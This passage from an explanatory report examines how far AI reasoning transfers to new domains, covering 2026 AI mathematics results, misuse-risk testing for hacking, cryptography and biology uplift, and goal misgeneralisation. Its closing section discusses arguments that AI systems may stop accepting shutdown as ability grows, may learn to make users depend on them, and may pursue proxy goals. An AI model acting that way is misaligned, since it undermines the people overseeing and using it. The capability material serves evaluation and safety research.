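So practice at combining string functions doubled accuracy on an arithmetic game, but only in a model that already knew the basics of the game. The complete failure in the last row is a little surprising, since Llama-3.1-8B could already add and multiply. It may have lacked the answer format, or practice at trying combinations, more than the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues say only that having the basic skills was sufficient for learning to combine them, not that it was strictly necessary.

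Together, the three studies suggest that transfer depends on how much the model already knows about the target task: the method must carry over, and the model must also know the new subject's facts and basic steps and be familiar with its wording. This is consistent with the small-model experiment in which breadth transfer failed until about 1% of pretraining came from the new setting. A tester can check for this knowledge before deployment with little effort. In contract law, for example, the tester can first ask single-step questions, such as whether a given clause counts as a penalty, and then questions that combine several such steps. If the model fails the single-step questions, better reasoning learned elsewhere is unlikely to help. If it passes those but fails the combined questions, further training may help.

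Scores can easily mislead such a tester. Hu and colleagues, for example, report that a model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, and they count this as a failure to transfer. But PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so blind guessing should score about a third. A score of 3% almost certainly means that the scoring program could not parse most of the answers, so the drop is not useful evidence about medical reasoning.

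### Four substitutes for knowing the training data

Outsiders cannot sort benchmarks this way for a frontier model, so they have to use problems that its training data is unlikely to contain. The options below run roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

**Problems written after the training cutoff.** A model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when its training ended, but a new question may closely resemble older ones, and a model with web access may find the answer online. First Proof, which eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, addressed the risk of models finding answers online. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) reports that the organisers chose ten research problems they had recently solved but not published. They released the questions on 5 February and kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February.

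Keeping the answers secret prevents models from copying them, but the problems may still have been close to the existing literature. Each solution was at most about five pages long. With ten problems, solving one more raises the score by 10 percentage points.

**Rewritten problems** are questions that the model may have seen, changed so that the memorised answer is wrong. Medical licensing questions suit this well because they are widely available online and models score highly on them. The tester can replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that works through the case should reject every remaining diagnosis, while one that relies on having seen the question may pick the option most similar to the memorised answer.

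The tester then compares each question with its altered twin. Let b be the number of pairs where the model gets only the original right, and c the number where it gets only the altered version right. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used to compare models before and after training, computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

With 100 pairs, b = 20 and c = 5, this gives 9, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large less than 1% of the time. The calculation leaves out pairs where the model gets both right or both wrong, because they provide no evidence about the effect of the change.

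A significant drop still has several possible causes. The altered question may be harder, so one clinician should check it and others should answer it. Models may also be biased against choosing "none of the other answers", which the tester can check by adding that option to some questions where it is wrong and measuring how often the model chooses it. Even a model that passes may have been trained on many altered questions, since textbook authors also vary their cases.

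**Interactive tasks with unfamiliar rules** give the model no written question to recognise. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The model has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

A high score on games that the organisers have kept private is good evidence that the model learned something new during the test. The evidence would be weaker if the developer had trained the model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders may be unable to find out whether that happened. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to work out the rules, misread the grid or lost track of its earlier moves. Giving the model the rules in writing would help to separate these causes, because a model that still loses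 has a problem other than working out the rules.

**Problems that nobody had solved** give the strongest evidence of the four, since there was no solution to memorise. Many have come from mathematics since May 2026.

### The mathematics results of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. The previous six months had brought solutions to 32 of the top 100, more than the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had brought more than four.

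That is a remarkable change. Many open problems have stayed open because few people tried them, but that is much less plausible for the hundred that mathematicians mention most. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* makes a similar point about ten results from August 2026, all on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

Another objection is that a single lucky example is enough to solve some problems. In July, a Claude model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a polynomial function can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who thought this revealed essentially nothing about what AI can do. There are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them far faster than people.

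That may be fair for the Jacobian conjecture, but it does not explain most of the results. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results are counterexamples. djbinder found that, across the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### What was new in one proof

Counts are weak evidence of whether the models reasoned in new ways, so it helps to look at one result closely. The most striking of the October proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A zero is a complex number at which the function equals 0. The zeros whose positions were in question all lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line of that strip, where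 the real part is 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a thin region along each edge of the critical strip, and that region narrows further up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that bound is about 10^21, while the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10^12.

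Leech and colleagues cite a new sieve (a technique for counting primes by filtering out other numbers) as original. The proof's stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. One reader they quote saw "nothing much" original in the proof. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

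These judgements are compatible. Most of the ingredients were in the literature, and so very probably in the training data, but the literature lacked the knowledge that these two methods could work together and the sieve that made them do so. In the earlier translation example, a model reaches German by way of French because both steps are familiar and the route is obvious. Here, most of the work was finding a route that nobody knew existed.

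Another October result departs further from the usual approach. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because the usual argument needed a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a definition. Under OMEGA's categories, this would probably count as transformative, since the old method had stalled and the model used a different one.

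The full Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November, but that proof is less useful as evidence about extrapolation because an outsider cannot tell how far the AI would have got alone. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it with internal Claude models for about six weeks. According to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Alpöge proposed the initial strategy, and the AI later contributed several surprising and essential steps.

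### From "unsolved" to "out-of-distribution"

Solving a problem no human has solved does not by itself show that a model is reasoning beyond its training distribution, for several reasons.

A problem on a list of open problems may already have a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a public list of Erdős problems, on which 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the old solution. Such an oversight is plausible for obscure problems but very unlikely for one as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

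A more serious gap is that a new result can come from old tools, as the unit-distance proof showed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the October proofs joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, using more knowledge than any one person has.

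Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, which is a fair description of recombination on this scale. But mathematics is one of the subjects that developers train models on most heavily. The solutions therefore show that the models are very good at breadth transfer among subjects they know well, which is different from coping with a subject they hardly know.

Researchers occasionally also borrow techniques from models. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit-distance disproof in May, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. The model's combination of tools was evidently new enough to be useful to them.

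The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* complained that OpenAI had presented the unit-distance result without controls. It argued that the company had probably tried many Erdős problems before solving one, so the success might reflect a wide search, an unusually easy problem or better prompting rather than a more able model. A mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. The objection is a good one against the claim that the new model was a leap forward, but weaker against the claim that language models can solve such problems, since two of them produced this result. The reproduction is also not quite a fair test, because a person who knows that a conjecture is false, and roughly why, can steer a model towards the answer.

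Searching can mean trying many problems or making many attempts at one, and the 2026 results include both. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, while the October results came mainly from trying many problems. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most runs used a single prompt telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The zeta-function proof was one of the few exceptions, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the rest.

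Search alone cannot explain such results, because random attempts would not produce a correct 199-page proof. Each attempt has to be good enough that one in a manageable number succeeds. But selection affects what we can infer from the successes about the next problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which of its roughly 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. Researchers would need that list to check whether the model failed more often on problems far from existing methods, which is the measurement that bears most directly on extrapolation.

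A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this because every failure stays visible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes one such list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which sorts unsolved problems by how significant mathematicians consider them. Epoch AI treats results such as the unit-distance disproof as existence proofs, which show that an AI can make a highly significant contribution but not how often it will.

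The last gap comes from checking. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer verify every step of an argument, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. A person still has to confirm that the proof answers the intended question. On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents had reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November, some agents produced valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site now separates these proofs, and results that were already known, from the rest.

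### Tasks that no program can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think automatic checking makes a large difference. They accept that AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. Their project CRUX gives agents long, messy tasks, including AI research from start to finish. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

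The small-model results of Hu and colleagues support this, since gains from training on mathematics and programming did not carry over to law, medicine or finance. A plausible cause is that RLVR needs an automatic check, so developers can apply it most easily to tasks like mathematics and programming.

But some of the gap may come from how easily answers can be checked, rather than from reasoning ability. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, independently each time, at both a mathematical task and a legal one. With 50 attempts and a reliable checker, it will produce a correct proof more than 99% of the time. A lawyer who has no checker and takes the first answer will get a good one 10% of the time. A fair comparison would score a single, unfiltered attempt in each field. If OpenAI's model had presented answers to all 4,000 problems with equal confidence, a reader with no means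 of checking them would have had to pick out the 234 full solutions by eye.

The rejected papers also need a control group of papers that people wrote under the same conditions, because reviewers reject most papers that human researchers submit to leading conferences. An unambiguous rejection still suggests that the agents' papers were not close to being accepted.

The mathematics results also count against a strict divide between checkable and open-ended work. A checker can confirm a finished proof but can't identify the more promising of two half-formed ideas, and a model that finds a 199-page proof has to make many such choices. Some of the judgement that open-ended work needs must therefore develop even when only the final result earns a reward. It is still unknown how much of that judgement carries over to fields where people can't agree on the final result. Kapoor and colleagues plan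 to repeat their evaluations with newer models, and those repeats will matter more than the first round because only repeated rounds can show whether a gap is growing.

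## Assessing misuse risk as reasoning ability extends

If reasoning carries over from one subject to another, it will carry over to some dangerous ones. A developer may train a model on mathematics and programming and find that it has also become good at breaking into computers, which nobody trained it to do or thought to test for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) noted that frontier models often have capabilities their developers did not foresee.

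A harmful skill need not be entirely new to the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task can be absent from the training objective and still closely resemble material from pretraining. Much dangerous knowledge is probably already in textbooks and manuals, but the model makes too many mistakes to put it together. Mistakes compound over a long task, so a model that makes somewhat fewer of them may suddenly be able to finish a harmful task, even though a test of the previous model showed almost no ability to do it.

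Papers on reasoning methods usually give misuse risk a few lines at the end. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that "stronger reasoning ability is inherently dual-use", lists cyber misuse among the dangers and recommends safeguards for highly capable models. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) attribute most of the risk to frontier models and doubt that their own work adds to it, except perhaps by spreading capabilities more widely. That view is reasonable for small models that repair short programs, but other developers can try a published method on much larger models. The method's inventors usually have no means of testing those models for harm, so the testing falls to whoever trains or deploys them.

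### Where Claude Mythos Preview got its hacking skill

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations, is the clearest case so far. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that, when asked, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In a test on the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts.

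Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and credit general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the worry that general improvements can produce abilities open to misuse has come true in a frontier model.

The rival hypothesis is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on cyberattacks directly. Hacking is very well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of software to practise on, and a company that already trains coding agents has most of the equipment. Mythos Preview also seemed to improve far more at hacking than at most other things, and a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training. But the people who suggest this have no inside information and are inferring it from the pattern of scores.

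In its strong form, the hypothesis contradicts Anthropic's statement, and Anthropic is in a better position to know because it built the model. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out related training. Training a model to find and fix bugs would teach it much of what an attacker needs, and Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements help with both patching and exploiting flaws. Practice on thousands of bug-fixing tasks would fit both accounts fairly well.

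The spike may also be smaller than it looks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with this model, Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That would put Anthropic about six months ahead of its usual pace in general ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a similar index made up only of cybersecurity tests and places the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The two figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the model's hacking ability rose much more than its general ability.

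Anthropic could largely settle the matter by showing an outside auditor the tasks it used in reinforcement learning. If some of them rewarded working exploits, the rival hypothesis is at least partly right. Saved versions of the model from different points in training would show when the skill appeared, and whether it rose steadily with general coding ability or jumped when security tasks were added. A more expensive test would be to train a copy without any security tasks, including defensive ones, and compare the two. Outsiders can only examine the pattern of scores. General improvement should also raise scores on other demanding technical skills that developers have little reason to train, while under direct training those scores should lag.

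Developers have to test for hacking skill whatever its source. If the skill came from general improvement, every developer who makes a model better at coding and reasoning will also make it better at hacking, intentionally or not. If it came from direct training, a developer can leave hacking tasks out, but a group with a weaker model and the right tasks could build the skill on purpose.

The model can also cause harm just by recombining known techniques, the weaker of the explanations for the mathematics results. Carlini and colleagues tested it on unknown flaws to rule out memorised solutions, because it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when working on known ones. But they describe writing exploits as mostly chaining familiar techniques, and add that most human experts work the same way.

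### What the official tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own tests in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Others, called cyber ranges, simulate a whole network. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

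| Test | Model | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles | Mythos Preview | 50 million | 73% solved |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, never completed |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 steps on average, completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
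| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025.

The step averages for The Last Ones show how a modest gain in reliability can produce a new ability. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 steps implies an error rate of about 4.7% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 2.4%. Halving the error rate would raise the chance of finishing from 22% to 46%. The actual counts were lower, at none and three out of ten, perhaps because the later steps are harder. Completed attacks alone would have given no warning before Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps already gave some.

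With ten attempts, the rise from three completions to six could easily be chance. The results are lower bounds, because scores were still rising when the model reached 100 million tokens. On the other hand, the ranges had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

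AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, and their horizons were too long for the tasks to measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of more than 8 hours on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

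A test is saturated when models already score as high as the test allows. It can still show that a model has the skills it tests, but it doesn't measure harder ones. Two models that both score 100% may differ enormously on a task that takes an expert a week, and neither score is evidence that the model would fail that task. A developer therefore can't use a saturated test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill, or that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one with the same score. A test can also be saturated at scores well below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty or impossible tasks.

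In the spring, there was confusion about how GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview compared at hacking. According to Epoch AI, people concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview partly because many of the first benchmarks were close to saturated, and partly because some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) then reported results on harder tests. In one, models had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. In another, with defences on, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of control for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model in the same standard set-up reached it for any.

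Scores near zero are similarly uninformative. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored almost 0% on writing exploits unaided, which gave little idea of how the next model would perform.

### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence finds a clear advance in writing exploits. On the cybersecurity index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about 7. Epoch AI is much less sure about an advance in finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

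The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners, so their experience helps compare Mythos Preview with earlier tools. The model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools. But curl is only one project and has few flaws left to find, so this result isn't conclusive. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately, which saves people a lot of checking.

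A misuse assessment that compares models at the same number of tokens can overstate how much a new, expensive model adds for an attacker on a fixed budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in tests by the security company XBOW. But XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

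### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is closer to what developers train for, because breaking a cipher is largely a mathematical problem. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about tests of their unreleased models. Working independently, each company had discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people had believed. The flaws come from the mathematics behind those methods, so they have existed from the start. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist quantum computers.

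The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. Both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and critical systems will move earlier. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

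So much secrecy makes this weak evidence about extrapolation. Outsiders can't tell how hard the problems were, how much people guided the models, or whether either company had trained its model on cryptography. The discoveries are better evidence about how widely the ability may spread. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so the ability probably doesn't depend on one developer's special method, and other developers with similar models may achieve it too.

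It also shows the value of testing models before release. Both companies were deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography. A software company can often fix a flaw with an update, but fixing a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics means replacing the algorithm everywhere, which takes months or years. If the companies had waited for evidence of misuse, defenders would have lost that time.

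### Whether models help people do biology

In biology, the worry is mainly that a model could help a person make a dangerous virus. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do with a model and without one. The uplift ratio is

U = (success rate with the model) / (success rate without it).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading models plus the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Four people with the models completed the core stages (5.2%),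 compared with five without them (6.6%).

The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people in either group succeeded that the models could still have more than doubled the success rate. Detecting a doubling reliably would have taken roughly 300 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task, again with an interval that includes no effect. People with the models did have higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

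The models' mistakes partly explain the disappointing result. In one task, participants placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Tests on a computer give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on a study of 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But participants can copy the model's answers, so the ratio may reflect the model's score more than the person's ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties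 by early 2025. The laboratory trial began a few months later, and the novices in it did not visibly benefit from that sort of expertise.

Planning trials fall in between, since participants write a plan but do not carry it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in one such trial. In the most recent, reported in November's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either Beam, a new model from the company Reflection, or the existing Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help, while acknowledging a small sample and a significant outlier. Those limitations are reasons to draw no conclusion from the trial, rather than a reassuring one. Comparing two models also shows only which of them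 helps more, not how much either adds to what people could do alone.

All of the laboratory evidence is old for this field. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. The evidence also concerns novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

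### Putting an assessment together

An assessment should start by naming the harm precisely enough to test for it. "A person with no security training takes over a small company's network in a week, for less than $5,000" specifies an actor, an outcome, a time and a budget, each of which affects the test, while "cyber risk" is too vague. The description should also include the tools the model will have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends evaluating the actual deployment, because new tools and instructions can change what a model can do.

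The tester breaks the harmful task into steps and looks for harmless tasks that need the same skills, as Hong and colleagues did. Scores on the separate steps give a better idea of what later models may be able to do than a score on the whole task. If a model succeeds at three steps 90% of the time and at a fourth 5% of the time, it completes the whole task only 3.6% of the time, which looks safe. But if the next model reaches 80% on the fourth step, the success rate for the whole task rises to 58%. The weakest step is therefore the one to test again with every new version.

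Next, the tester should raise the token budget until accuracy levels off, or report the result as a lower bound if it doesn't. The budget should at least match what the attacker could afford. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times to search one operating system for flaws, and found several dozen for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

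The right measure of success also depends on the attacker. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who can check each attempt automatically, but pass@1 is a better measure if each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

The tester should then compare the result with what people can do unaided and report both success rates. A ratio alone can mislead, because tripling a success rate of 0.1% matters less than raising one from 20% to 40%. At least one comparison group should have no model at all. Comparing a new model only with models already on the market, as the Beam trial did, isolates what one release adds but can hide the cumulative effect. If each of five successive models helps attackers 1.3 times as much as the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the help grows by a factor of 3.7 overall.

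Finally, the developer has to set the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to decide that the measured uplift is acceptable. One way to choose a threshold is to estimate how much a given result would raise the chance of the harm itself. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives the developer a basis for debating the threshold in advance.

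The rule should apply to the top of the uncertainty interval, not to the best estimate. The mid-2025 models pass with a threshold of 5, because the top of the interval in the laboratory trial is 2.62, but with a threshold of 2 the same trial is inconclusive, even though its best estimate is below 1. A developer who looked only at the best estimate could pass almost any model by running a very small trial. The threshold should also leave a margin for improvements in later versions, because the released model may be newer than the one tested.

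### What limits harm besides reasoning

Many people think this puts too much weight on reasoning. They argue that an attacker's main difficulties are getting materials, acquiring practical skill and getting past defenders, and that a model that reasons better does little to ease any of them.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view. About 95% of participants failed, even with leading models, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention. But the trial doesn't show that practical skill will remain an obstacle, because some failures came from bad advice, which better models should correct. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. If machines take over more of the handwork, a novice's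 lack of practical skill will matter less.

The argument is weaker for hacking, which needs no special materials. There it depends mostly on defenders, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. People worried at first that they would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defence. XBOW's tests also give the argument some support. Mythos Preview's performance fell more when it lost access to a running system than when it lost the source code, and defenders can often restrict access to running systems.

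However, defenders have to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. People have to confirm each serious flaw, report it, write a fix and get users to install it, whereas the model turned some known flaws into working exploits in under a day. Defenders may well have the advantage eventually, but attackers may have it for the first few years.

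Practical barriers limit misuse least in cryptography, because finding a mathematical weakness depends mostly on reasoning and requires no laboratory, materials or contact with the target. An attacker would still need to intercept data and might need a lot of computing power, but skilled groups already have both. Misuse testing should therefore give most weight to reasoning in domains where it is the main thing an attacker lacks. In biology, it is more useful to measure whether people using the model get better at the practical steps that still stop them.

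## Testing whether safe conduct extends as far as ability

A model can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has learned to manage orders for an office supplier and then takes over ordering for a hospital pharmacy. Someone will quickly notice if it can't do the new job. But if it does the job well and bypasses the rule about who must approve certain drugs, nobody has a reason to check whether it followed the rule, because the orders still arrive on time.

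Alignment usually means how well a model's aims match those of the people it serves. Developers train alignment much as they train ability, with examples and rewards from a limited range of situations, so both have to carry over to new ones. Researchers disagree about which carries over further.

### Why ability might carry over further

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives the best-known argument that ability extends further than safe conduct. Soares argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because they all depend on the same logic and the same world. A system that has learned some of these lessons therefore tends to learn the rest. But a system can be good at reaching goals whatever those goals are, and no similar process leads it to adopt the goals its developers intended. Soares expects that some system will eventually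 become competent in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, and that habits like accepting shutdown will then fail, partly because they interfere with almost any goal. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, which gave humans appetites for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of making reproduction their goal.

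*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a more everyday version of the argument that using a model tends to correct flaws in its abilities but not, by default, flaws in its aims. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When the model relies on this to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and a capable model can trace and correct the mistake. Now suppose flawed data has taught a model to make its users depend on it. Acting on that aim does not make any calculation fail, so the model has no error to trace.

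The evolution analogy is weak evidence because it is a single case and because natural selection could neither foresee problems nor intervene, whereas Soares accepts that developers can do both. He also admits that his view is awkward to test, since he would not count good answers to moral questions against it and expects little further warning before the turn. The point about self-correction is stronger, but it applies best to a system working alone. When users complain or a monitor raises an alarm, bad conduct does draw corrective feedback.

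### Goal misgeneralisation

Small experiments had already produced a mild version of the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

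Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and define it formally. Let τ be a record of what the agent did, R a reward function it might be pursuing, and d a fixed routine with no goal. They compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R) with p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d),

where η says how plausible each reward function or routine was beforehand. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and p_agent is on average the larger, which means that pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than blind routine does.

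In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. They count a model as capable if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, and in each one the model first asked the user for two unknown values. When the user then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The worked examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking a question before answering.

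In another of their examples, the length of the game changed. Agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around. In 200-step games, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were dead, at the expense of collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had seen the monsters disappear, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games. Depth extrapolation can therefore change what a system should do, as well as how long it must do it.

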